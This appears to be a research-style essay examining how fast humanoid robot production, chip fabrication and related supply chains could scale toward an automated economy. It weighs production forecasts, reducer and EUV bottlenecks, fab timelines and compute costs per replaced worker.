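A guide at UBTECH's showroom told 최 in October 2026 that the company's Walker S2 robot works at about 30–40% of human efficiency, and expected robots to approach human productivity in three to five years. The efficiency figure is a company estimate rather than the result of an independent test, and the task isn't specified, though companies have little reason to understate how well their robots work.

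A robot's performance on a task it has practiced also reveals little about how it will handle a new one. For *Evaluating π0 in the Wild* (2025), researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried to measure how well a robot handles unfamiliar tasks. They took π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements, and ran it on a robot arm in their own laboratory. Over more than 300 trials of everyday tasks, the robot got about 42% of the way through a task on average. Unfinished attempts earned partial credit, so the share of tasks it completed cannot have been higher. The robot sometimes froze partway through a task or misjudged an object's height.

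Developers have released newer models since then, so 42% may no longer be the limit in late 2026. But it is far below the 99% that Figure wanted on a single rehearsed task. A robot that repairs machines would constantly face unfamiliar situations, because machines break down in different ways.

Slow robots could still be worth buying. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in about 1,000 hours, or six weeks. At 35% of human speed, it would take about 17 weeks.

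Supervision affects this calculation much more than speed does. At 35% of human speed, the robot does $10.50 worth of work an hour, so a $30-an-hour technician would have to look after at least three robots to cover the technician's wages. If each robot needs help often, the saving disappears. The calculation also depends on how many hours the robot works. Figure 02 took several months to accumulate the 1,000 hours that Binder's robot works in six weeks.

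### Is control the only thing missing?

Binder thinks that robot hardware is already good enough. He argues that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but because they could not see or think, either programmers had to specify every motion in advance, at great expense, or a person had to operate them. As evidence that the hardware is adequate, he cites skilled work that people have done by remote control, including underwater construction and surgery.

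The argument is strong as far as basic ability goes. Binder adds that AI systems can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, which suggests that they don't need a perfect copy of the human hand. But he also notes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present, so operators could be slow and expensive and still be useful. A factory that has to make its own replacement within a year or so also needs machines that are fast, cheap and durable.

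Engineers could distinguish between the two explanations by having a trained person remotely operate a Walker S2 on the same task the robot does by itself. If the person worked at close to normal human speed, the robot's 30–40% would mostly reflect poor control. If the person was as slow as the robot, better AI would help much less, and the arms, hands or sensors would need to improve.

Touch is the sense that remote operators most often lack. Binder's example of split-hook prostheses shows how much people can do without feeling in their fingers. However, the wearer still gets some feedback from the pull of the cable that works the hook. Many early manipulators for radioactive material also carried forces back to the operator's hand through mechanical linkages. Surgical robots are a better example for Binder, because surgeons used them for two decades with little or no force feedback and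 judged tension by eye.

Touch probably matters most where a camera's view is blocked, such as when a connector slides into a socket or a screw enters a thread. Figure 03's hands have touch sensors and cameras in the palms, which Adcock says are meant to improve precision and dexterity. Factories can also reduce the need for touch. A screwdriver that measures torque can detect a crossed thread, and engineers can redesign a connector so that it guides itself into place.

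**Wear** is a hardware problem that better software can reduce but not remove, because a cable that bends thousands of times a day wears out even if the software moves the joint gently. The forearm was the part of Figure 02 that failed most often at BMW. Figure attributes this to the difficulty of fitting three directions of movement into a small space and getting rid of heat. It removed a circuit board and moving cables from the wrist of the next model.

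How much this matters depends on repair time as well as on how often parts fail:

*share of time available* = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time).

A robot that fails after every 100 hours of operation and takes ten hours to repair is available 91% of the time. UBTECH claims that the Walker S3's detachable arms and hands cut repair time by 76%, which in this example would raise availability to 98% without making any part last longer. Robots might eventually swap these parts themselves. UBTECH says the Walker S2 can already change its own battery in about three minutes. The broken arm would still need repair, and in a closed production loop machines would have to do that too.

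The cost of training data is the objection that best fits Binder's claim. Davidson and Hadshar point out that data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Developers now pay people to operate robots remotely, then train models on the recordings. Robots at work also generate data, and UBTECH hopes to use it to improve its models, which would let its robots take on more work. The 1,250 hours from BMW would be valuable for learning how a forearm fails, but for most of that time the same robot was picking up the same kinds of sheet metal.

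A shortage of data delays progress in robot control rather than hardware. This supports Binder's view that control is the limit, but makes it harder to predict when that limit will go away. Binder doesn't discuss the shortage, but he argues that an AI able to do every remote job would have mastered continual learning, the ability to keep picking up new skills as it works. People can learn to load sheet metal onto a fixture in a few tries. If AI systems come to learn that quickly, the shortage will matter much less. Otherwise, each new factory task may require months of demonstrations and corrections from people.

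## How quickly robots can be built in large numbers

Even an AI that could control any robot would be limited by the number of robots available, and manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. In a report for Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how fast output could rise if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers would run the expansion.

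| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The humanoid figure is consistent with other counts. Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoids and quadrupeds, shipped over 5,500 humanoids in 2025, which it put at 32.4% of the world total, according to KBC's *China's humanoid robot revolution gains momentum as industry moves towards mass adoption*. That implies about 17,000 worldwide. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, up 272% on a year earlier, according to Sputnik's *China Takes 97% of H1 Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). At that rate, shipments double about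 every six months.

If the trend lasted until 2031, the world would be making about 75 million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière don't trust this projection. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers today want humanoids for research or publicity, because the robots can do little useful work. In August 2026 Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said that the company's robots were still less efficient than human workers and had to learn each new task from scratch, according to Reporter.gr's *Τα ανθρωποειδή ρομπότ μπορεί να απέχουν 10 χρόνια από τη «στιγμή ChatGPT»*. Chinese regulators have slowed share listings by humanoid makers while they examine whether revenue from state-backed projects reflects real demand, as The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector* reports.

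Humanoid makers have barely begun to invest in automated production lines, and doing so could keep production growing fast once the robots are useful. Still, quadrupeds are a better guide to how fast production can grow, because customers already use them for inspection and security.

Growth in robotic arms may no longer be slow. Chinese factories made 794,781 industrial robots in the first nine months of 2026, 29% more than a year earlier, according to 24 Chasa's *Акциите на китайския производител на роботи Unitree поскъпнаха с над 16%*. That is more than Denain and Rivière's total for the whole world in 2025, so the Chinese count presumably includes more kinds of machine.

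### What wars did to production

Denain and Rivière looked for cases where a sudden shock raised demand for complicated goods. The yearly multiplier in the table is one year's output divided by the previous year's, and the last column is the multiplier after the shock divided by the multiplier before it.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
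| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| World production of first-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They take an acceleration of 1.4 to 2.2 from the cases they consider most comparable. This range excludes synthetic rubber, which grew fastest because it started from almost nothing, but even so took four years to become an industry. It also excludes drones, which have the smallest acceleration in the table. Ukraine's drone makers began in small workshops without traditional factories and still reached more than two million drones a year, which shows that some products depend little on large plants.

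Quadruped output now doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by an acceleration of 1.4 to 2.2 gives yearly growth of 3.2- to 5.1-fold, or a doubling every five to seven months. Denain and Rivière give doubling times of five to eight months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots.

For humanoid robots, they suppose the shock comes at the end of 2027, when output has reached about 200,000 a year and growth has slowed to a doubling every nine months. Output would then multiply by 3.5 to 5.5 each year, instead of 2.5. After three years it would be 44 to 170 times higher, at 9 to 34 million a year, which they round to 10–30 million.

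The result depends heavily on the nine-month doubling time, which Denain and Rivière assumed. If the doubling time had instead slowed to 18 months, the same calculation would give between 2 and 9 million. They are also unsure whether the comparison with wars overestimates or underestimates how fast robot production could grow. Robots that could replace most manual labour would attract far more money than any product in the table, but wartime governments could order whole industries to convert.

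### Factories and their staff

A manufacturer that needs more capacity has to put up a building, install and test precision equipment, and train people to run it. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think 6–9 months is realistic for a Chinese robot factory if cost is not a constraint, though 10–12 months is more usual. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more.

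Western firms can save time by converting car plants, which takes 6–10 months in the United States. Tesla has since converted a line at its plant in Fremont, California. The last Model S and Model X cars left the plant in early May 2026, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus el mismo día* (2026), and Tesla announced on 21 October that production of its Optimus humanoid had begun in the same space. Clearing out the old line took 46 days, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. The whole conversion took less than six months, but a line that has just started production is still far from running at full speed.

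Denain and Rivière base their estimate of floor space on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant owned by the American company Agility Robotics, with a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume it will reach 60% of the target, which gives 0.09 robots a year per square foot, close to the 0.1 vehicles that car plants produce. At the assumed rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet, or 20 plants on the scale of Tesla's in Texas. RoboFab now makes only 150–500 robots a year, at most a twelfth of the output they assume, so the comparison with car plants supports their figure better than RoboFab's current production does.

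Building those 20 plants would take about 40,000 construction workers, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000 people. The estimate for running them looks low because RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and if they made 6,000 robots a year, making 10 million a year at the same productivity would take about 830,000 people. Denain and Rivière acknowledge that RoboFab's staffing implies a higher number, but expect larger plants to use labour more efficiently. Even 830,000 is a small workforce by the standards of Chinese manufacturing, so recruitment probably wouldn't be the main obstacle.

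### Why gearboxes limit the number of robots

Suppliers already make most robot parts in enormous numbers. They produce about seven billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, the gearboxes in robot joints that lower a motor's speed to increase its torque, or turning force. Without a reducer, a small motor could not lift a heavy limb. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers.

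Denain and Rivière calculate a ceiling for each part:

*robots per year* = world output of the part per year / number of that part in each robot.

| Reducer | World output per year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary, for load-bearing joints such as thighs | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal, common in elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave, for tight spaces such as wrists | 12 million | 12 | 1,000,000 |

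A robot needs all three types, so the lowest ceiling applies. That ceiling, 500,000 robots a year, is about 30 times the output of 2025. It is a theoretical maximum because it assumes other customers, including makers of industrial arms, give up every reducer they now buy. The next limits are higher. Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders (which measure a joint's position) would allow 1.25 million humanoids a year, and servo motors about 4.5 million.

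Elon Musk gave a much lower estimate of the supply of strain wave reducers at Tesla's annual meeting in December 2026. According to 肖 (2026), in *马斯克重磅表态*, he told shareholders that a million robots would need about 14 million reducers, roughly six times what the world makes. World output would then be about 2.3 million a year, a fifth of Denain and Rivière's figure and enough for only about 167,000 robots. The two estimates nearly agree on how many reducers each robot needs but differ on supply. One count may include smaller or less precise gears that the other leaves out. If Musk's figure is right, the ceiling of 500,000 robots is about three times too high.

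Dexterous hands would further raise demand for parts. Denain and Rivière base their parts list on a fairly simple robot, but they count roughly 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand of the current Optimus. If most manufacturers copied that design, each robot might need three times as many reducers, many of them very small. Robots for warehouse work and light manufacturing could avoid this increase by using simple grippers, and better software can sometimes make up for a crude hand.

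Reducer makers can expand much more easily than chip makers. They work to tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need clean rooms. Chinese firms have entered the business, accept lower profits than their Japanese rivals, and are located near the companies that assemble robots. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current plans. They think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible after a demand shock.

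### Output by 2030

The limits on factories and parts lead to lower numbers than the wartime comparison does. If the shock came at the end of 2027, manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity, which would leave about two years of full-speed production. Denain and Rivière estimate the yearly rate of humanoid output that the world could reach by the end of 2030:

- 1.5–3 million is clearly achievable.
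- 5–10 million is plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories open on time.
- More than 15 million would take unusual luck, and probably simple robots without dexterous hands.

These ranges closely follow their assumptions about reducers. Ten times the present ceiling is 5 million robots, and 30 times is 15 million. Expanding that much over three years would mean multiplying reducer output by 2.2 to 3.1 each year, which is within the range of the wartime cases. Forecasts that don't assume a shock are far lower. The market research firm IDC expects just over 510,000 humanoids to ship in 2030, according to Kiến Thức's *Unitree lên sàn bùng nổ, phản ánh bức tranh ngành robot*.

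Even if factories made ten million robots a year, the fleet would be small compared with the human workforce. If each robot lasted three years, the fleet would level off at 30 million. Working day and night at human speed, these robots could do the work of perhaps 125 million people. Manufacturing, mining and construction employ more than 800 million.

Denain and Rivière's timelines leave out robots building robots, the feedback that an industrial explosion depends on. They expect this feedback to shorten the timelines once manufacturers have deployed the first few waves of capable robots. Based on their staffing figures, it would make little difference before then, because employers could find enough people for the assembly jobs. Robots would help sooner with work that is slow for reasons other than a shortage of workers, for example by continuing construction overnight.

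### Converting the world's car plants

An earlier estimate by Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, is about a hundred times higher. The world makes around 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kilograms each is 135 billion kilograms of machinery. Todd divides this by 80 kilograms per robot and halves the result to allow for imperfect conversion from car to robot production, getting about 850 million robots. He rounds this to a billion a year, a rate that could perhaps be reached in under five years.

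A humanoid weighs about a twentieth as much as a car but needs a similar amount of factory space per unit built, so estimating a car plant's potential robot output by weight would greatly overstate it. By Denain and Rivière's figures for output per square foot, the plants that make 90 million cars a year have about 900 million square feet, enough to make roughly 80 million humanoids a year. Parts are a bigger obstacle than factory space. A billion robots with six planetary reducers each would need 2,000 times as many reducers as suppliers make now.

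One reader of Todd's post objected that factories usually stop for lack of materials rather than floor space, and that manufacturers still build machines with many precise joints by hand. The reader thought it would take 20 years to get from the laboratory to mass production. In Todd's own slow case, manufacturers cannot use car plants and output doubles every year, so it takes 17 years to go from 10,000 robots a year to a billion a year. A contributor to Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* guessed that it would take 10–20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots.

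Other readers expected faster growth. One used wartime aircraft production as a model and imagined robot output growing tenfold each year, which would take it from 10,000 to a billion in five years. If superintelligent AI ran the whole effort, that reader thought it would take about one year. But none of the industries that Denain and Rivière examined grew tenfold in a year. Even at synthetic rubber's 4.65-fold annual growth, the same increase would take seven and a half years. Another reader calculated that small self-copying robots, which nobody has yet built, could double in number every five weeks, reasoning that smaller machines work faster.

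The fastest guesses depend on assumptions about how much advanced AI could speed up construction and supply. Todd supposes AI could make robot production grow 2–10 times faster than any expansion in the historical record. Wartime production figures are not a test of this, because people ran the factories.

### Robots delivered and capacity announced

AgiBot, in Shanghai, is the largest humanoid maker by units. It shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and had built 20,000 in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*. The company cites a Counterpoint Research figure that puts its world share at 43.1%, which implies about 22,500 shipments worldwide. That is nearly a fifth more than Smart Analytics Global counted for the same period. Unitree built more than 6,500 humanoids in 2025, about a thousand more than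 it delivered, according to 24 Chasa.

Other well-known companies have mostly announced how many robots they could make or offer, not how many they have delivered. Figure said in March 2025 that the first line at its BotQ plant could make up to 12,000 humanoids a year. 1X, which makes a household humanoid called NEO, agreed in December 2025 to offer up to 10,000 of them to companies owned by the investment firm EQT between 2026 and 2030. UBTECH did report production, announcing in December 2025 that its 1,000th Walker S2 had come off the line in Liuzhou, nine months before it opened its 10,000-a-year plant there.

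Tesla has the largest plans and a poor record of meeting them. Musk predicted in January 2025 that the company would build roughly 10,000 Optimus robots that year. It missed the target entirely, and a year later he admitted that none of the robots were doing useful work in Tesla's factories, according to Electrek. Tesla designed the Fremont line to make a million robots a year and hopes eventually to make 10 million a year in Texas. Its second-quarter 2026 update cautioned that installed capacity is not the same as the current production rate. By early November, Tesla had not said how many robots Fremont had produced, according to Tesla Mag's *Optimus*.

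Musk now aims to make 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). That is just over a million a year, five times the world output Denain and Rivière expect by then and twice the limit they estimate reducer supply now sets. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that Musk has also warned of a slow initial increase, because Optimus has about 10,000 parts and the scarcest one will limit the pace. Tesla is developing its own gears to get around the shortage. It plans to keep the first 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks and collect training data, and does not expect to deliver to other companies until around the end of 2027.

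## Making chips without human hands

Robots need chips, so production cannot be fully automated while people still make those chips. Chip factories, or fabs, already run with very few people near the production machines. Most of the human work goes into building the fabs and making and maintaining their equipment.

### From quartz to a blank wafer

An AI chip starts as quartz, a mineral made of silicon and oxygen. An electric furnace heats it with carbon to drive off the oxygen, which leaves silicon about 99% pure. A chemical plant converts that silicon into a vapour, distils it and deposits it as a solid, with no more than about one foreign atom in a billion. A crystal-growing machine melts the purified silicon in a quartz crucible, dips in a small seed crystal and slowly pulls out a single large crystal. Wire saws slice the crystal into wafers, usually 300 millimetres across, and other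 machines polish them.

Software controls the temperatures, flows and crystal-pulling speed, but people tap the furnaces, load the crucibles, clean the equipment between crystals and fix whatever breaks. Much of the quartz pure enough for crucibles comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Flooding from Hurricane Helene shut down those mines in 2024. A fully automated supply chain would also need machines to repair flood-damaged roads and power lines.

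Fabs consume dozens of gases too. Many plants that separate nitrogen and oxygen from air run unattended under remote control. Drivers deliver the more dangerous gases in cylinders, which technicians connect and check for leaks.

### What machines do inside a fab

A fab builds circuits on a wafer one layer at a time. For each layer, machines typically deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it (lithography), etch away the unprotected material and clean the wafer. A leading-edge wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months.

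Hoists on ceiling rails carry wafers between machines in sealed boxes. Learn Semis' *Automation & Factory Systems*, a glossary, lists the other parts of the system, including automated storage for waiting boxes and software that tracks every batch. The software also sends each machine its recipe, the temperatures, pressures and times for that step. If measurements show that an etch was too shallow, control software can lengthen the next one without human input. Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe* reports that people are barely present in the most modern clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made.

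AI is taking over more of the monitoring. At a conference session described by SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, one team predicted the frequency of finished radio filters from measurements taken earlier in production, with an error below 0.02%. Other speakers used AI to classify problems, then fed the results into process control and maintenance. Robots also check conditions in the fab and on the level below it, which houses pumps and other support equipment, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*. SEMI's report describes the lights-out fab as an engineering roadmap, so it is still a plan. Process engineers still develop new recipes and trace defects that the software cannot explain.

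### Who repairs the machines

Maintenance is much less automated than production. *Lam Research Introduces Dextro* describes how a team takes a machine out of production, replaces filters, motors or worn parts, and wipes down every surface so that no particles reach the wafers. Sensors also need regular calibration.

Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition equipment, introduced Dextro, a maintenance robot with an arm on a mobile base, in December 2024. Dextro installs consumable parts more than twice as accurately as a person and tightens the bolts that seal vacuum chambers, a job that people get wrong up to 5% of the time, according to DIGITIMES. Several fabs already use it, and some may need such robots because they cannot hire enough technicians, as Plant Services' *Maintenance Mindset* explains. But a technician or engineer still operates each Dextro, so for now it probably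 does more to reduce errors than to save labour.

Robots could do more if equipment makers designed for them. Shim reports in *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation as a Key Enabler* that more than 97% of spare-parts logistics does not suit robotic handling. The industry has taken over eight years on average to get from recognising the need for standards to using them in fabs. SEMI blames incompatible equipment, data and packaging rather than a lack of technology, but it writes standards for the industry and so has a reason to prefer this diagnosis. A robot as adaptable as a technician could work on existing machines without new standards, but nobody has demonstrated one.

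### The machines that print the circuits

The most advanced chips depend on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, turning them into plasma that emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so it must travel through a vacuum and bounce off extremely smooth mirrors to reach the wafer.

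Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV lithography machines. It shipped 48 in 2025 for €11.6 billion, or about €240 million each, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese summary of the company's earnings call. EUV sales rose 39% that year, but Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* for the same call attributes part of the rise to higher prices, so the number of machines grew more slowly than sales. Newer models also process more wafers an hour. ASML's finance chief expects another significant rise in EUV revenue in 2026, according to *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*.

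ASML has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. The German company Carl Zeiss is the only one that can make the mirrors for its machines, and ASML had lent it €1.9 billion by the end of 2025 to help pay for expansion, according to an unsigned commentary on longform.social. ASML's staff assemble the machines in clean rooms, and its field engineers install them at the fab and keep them running. Servicing and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion, a quarter of all sales, according to ASML (2026).

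ASML makes fewer than one EUV machine a week, so an automated assembly line would cost more than it saved. That would change if demand rose sharply. If the world's fabs now have about 300 EUV machines, doubling that number in a year would require 300 more, six times ASML's 2025 output, and the next doubling would require 600. The first 300 would cost roughly €72 billion at 2025 prices. Buyers could probably raise that much, but Zeiss could not make enough mirrors until it had expanded, trained more people or automated its own work.

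### Packaging, memory and servers

After the last layer, machines test the wafer, saw it into chips and bond the good ones onto a base that connects them to memory, a process called packaging. Bonding machines place chips far more precisely than a person could. Technicians set up the machines, clear faults and investigate failures.

AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked vertically so that data travels a shorter distance. The South Korean company SK hynix had 58% of the HBM market by revenue in early 2026. In August its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said he expected the shortage of memory chips to last until the end of 2030, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026) reports that the company still expected this in October, after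 record quarterly revenue.

SK hynix broke ground that August on a packaging plant in Indiana costing over $4 billion. The plant will employ about 1,000 people and stack memory from wafers made in Korea, according to 황 (2026), in *곽노정 "메모리 공급 부족 2030년까지⋯美 추가 투자도 열려 있어*. Although the plant won't make the memory chips themselves, SK hynix expects it to take three years to start up, with the clean room finished in 2028 and volume production starting in the third quarter of 2029.

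Kwak's forecast deserves some caution because customers who fear a shortage are more willing to sign long contracts at high prices. He also expects supply and demand to become "more balanced" after 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *SK hynix open to more US investment, sees chip shortage until 2030*. But he is describing ordinary growth in AI computing, with humans doing the building. If companies also wanted memory for hundreds of millions of automated workers, the shortage could last longer.

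Workers still do much of the final step by hand. They slot circuit boards into servers, mount the servers in racks, and connect power, data cables and cooling hoses. Better design can remove some of this work. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, says the cable-free trays in its Vera Rubin racks make assembly and servicing up to 18 times as fast as in the previous generation. Fewer cables would also make the job easier for robots.

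### How long a new fab takes

John VerWey, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found in 2021 that fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production. Leading-edge fabs in the United States now take longer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced chips, has applied for tax relief on a fab in Brazos County, Texas, that it has not committed to building. Construction would start in 2027, commercial operation in 2031 and full operation in 2032, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*.

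| Year | Spending on buildings, $ billion | Spending on machinery and equipment, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.73 | – |
| 2028 | 2.59 | – |
| 2029 | 5.28 | 0.65 |
| 2030 | – | 9.05 |
| 2031 | – | 3.36 |
| 2032 | – | 0.96 |

The finished fab would employ 2,099 people, with almost $11 million of buildings and equipment for each. In Binder's data, the whole US economy has about $34 trillion of buildings and equipment, which is roughly $210,000 per worker, or about a fiftieth as much. By this measure, fabs are already among the most automated workplaces.

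A consultant's model for the project estimates an average of 9,841 construction workers a year from 2027 to 2029, with a peak of 18,134. Building the fab over those three years would take as much labour as running it for 14 years. An industry that had to double its fabs every year would need far more builders than operators, so it would benefit more from robots that can install pipes and wiring than from robots that can load wafers.

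A new fab also wastes many of its first chips. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If defects fall at random, then

*yield* = e^(−*AD*),

where *A* is the area of a chip in square centimetres and *D* is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A large AI processor covers about 8 square centimetres. With 0.5 defects per square centimetre, only about 2% of such chips would work, and with 0.1, 45% would. Designers improve on these figures by including spare circuits, which let them sell chips with minor faults.

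Raising yield is slow because a change at an early step can take three months to show its full effect on finished chips. If each three-month cycle removed 30% of the defects, cutting defects from 0.5 to 0.1 would take a little over a year. Engineers speed this up by measuring wafers partway through and running several experiments at once. AI could help them find the causes of defects faster, but the wafers would still take time to go through the machines.

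### Terafab

Elon Musk wants to build much faster than this. Terafab, a joint venture of SpaceX and Tesla, would make and package processors and memory at one site in Grimes County, Texas. Musk has called it important, and perhaps necessary, for making Optimus robots in large numbers, according to UNN's *Musk announced the timeline for the release of Terafab chips* (2026).

Work on the $16.8 billion first phase of SpaceX's TeraFab chip factory began in October 2026. It was the largest non-residential building project to start in the United States that month, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026). Graves (2026) reports in *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* that by early December SpaceX had filed more construction permits and expected the first phase to create 3,000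 jobs. Planning documents allow for up to four phases costing $55–119 billion in total, according to NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?*.

Musk hopes to make a test chip at a research fab in Austin in May or June 2027 and to reach volume production in Texas in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. That would be about two years after construction began, half the time TSMC allows for its own Texas fab. He put "big error bars" on the dates and called them very aggressive, according to The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*. When an analyst asked whether SpaceX had ordered any EUV machines, Musk thanked ASML for speeding up deliveries but did not answer directly. Unofficial reports put the first delivery in mid-2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026). Terafab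 plans to use a manufacturing process from Intel, so it should not have to develop its own.

The long-term target would cost far more than the announced budget. Musk wants Terafab to make enough chips each year to draw a terawatt, or a trillion watts, of power. If each wafer yields 60 large processors that draw a kilowatt each, that would take almost 17 million wafers a year. Tom's Hardware estimates that a fab module processing 20,000 wafers a month costs $25–35 billion, so Terafab would need about 70 of them, at $1.7–2.4 trillion. Even $119 billion would pay for only three to five modules, before counting any capacity for memory. The first phase is a real construction project, but it provides little evidence about whether the terawatt target is achievable.

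### Would chips be the main limit on growth?

Readers of Binder's first post on the doubling time of an automated economy disagreed with him about this. One thought that doubling leading-edge chip production would plausibly be the main limit on doubling physical capital, because the industry is very complex and has long lead times. That reader still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion, and suggested that chips might limit the fourth doubling rather than the first. Another reader thought the memory market showed what a chip shortage of this kind would look like.

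Binder replied that chips make up too small a share of capital to limit growth, even under pessimistic cost assumptions, and that the industry could offset long lead times by expanding production. He was describing an economy already arranged for fast growth, while his critics were mostly thinking about today's economy. He acknowledged that he had not investigated chips in detail and that the problem could be hidden within a larger sector in his data.

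His case rests on how much computation it takes to replace a worker. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for what is now Coefficient Giving, judged that 10^15 operations per second, or 1 PFLOP/s, is plausibly enough to match a human brain. Binder's server has eight Nvidia H100 processors and delivers about 30 PFLOP/s. With its share of the data centre's buildings, power and cooling, it costs $425,000. People work only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so replacing one takes an average of 0.23 PFLOP/s. The calculation is

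*workers replaced* = 30 / 0.23 ≈ 130.

That is about $3,300 of data centre per worker. Binder writes that the server would pay for itself in about a week, but at the $70,000 a year he assumes for a worker, it would take about 17 days. The difference hardly affects his argument, but the estimate of the brain's computation matters much more because Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude.

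| Computation to match a brain, operations per second | Workers replaced per server | Data-centre capital per worker | Share of today's $210,000 per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 13,000 | $33 | 0.02% |
| 10^14 | 1,300 | $330 | 0.2% |
| 10^15 | 130 | $3,300 | 1.6% |
| 10^16 | 13 | $33,000 | 16% |
| 10^17 | 1.3 | $330,000 | 160% |

Binder is right that computing is a small share of capital at the central estimate, and the share stays fairly modest in his pessimistic case, which multiplies the computation by ten. At the top of Carlsmith's range, however, data centres would cost more than all other capital combined, and Binder's reply would fail. Binder agrees that a thousandfold increase in computing costs could slow growth substantially, but he expects the cost of running AI systems to fall quickly.

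The 30 PFLOP/s figure is also a high estimate. Nvidia's processors reach it only in calculations that let them skip half the numbers; otherwise they run at about half that speed. Real programs also rarely reach the full rated speed. These corrections could reduce the 130 workers to perhaps 30, which is a large change, but the uncertainty about the brain is much larger.

The robot-control model π0, which performed poorly on unfamiliar tasks, runs on a single consumer graphics card that delivers well under 1 PFLOP/s. A robot that could do any manual job would probably need a larger model, but nobody knows how much larger.

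At the central estimate of the computation needed to match a brain, chips would not limit the first few million robots. Musk's companies plan to start running a cluster of 440,000 Nvidia processors by mid-2027, according to Tom's Hardware. Even if each processor were no faster than an H100, the cluster could control about 1.65 million robots continuously, more than three times the number of humanoids that Denain and Rivière think current reducer supplies could support in a year. If matching a brain took 100 times as much computation, the cluster could control only 16,500. Robot operators would also have to compete for processors with companies doing AI research or automating office work, which might pay more.

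Binder's reply about lead times also needs some qualification. If demand doubles every year and a fab takes four years to start production, its builders have to plan for 16 times today's demand, but they don't have to spend all the money at the start. In TSMC's Texas schedule, the average dollar is spent about 1.4 years before the first commercial output and 2.4 years before full operation. In an economy that doubles yearly, the capital not yet in use would have to be about 2.6 to 5 times larger than if fabs started up instantly.

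A fivefold increase applied to all data-centre capital would raise the share from 1.6% to 8%, which supports Binder. With ten times as much computation per worker, the share would rise from 16% to 80%, so long lead times matter much more if AI turns out to need a lot of computing. Binder assumes average waits of six months for buildings and one month for equipment across the whole economy, compared with about 2.5 years and nine months in the TSMC plan. His figures assume robots building around the clock, which might shorten the wait for fabs too, but a model with a separate delay for chips would be a better test.

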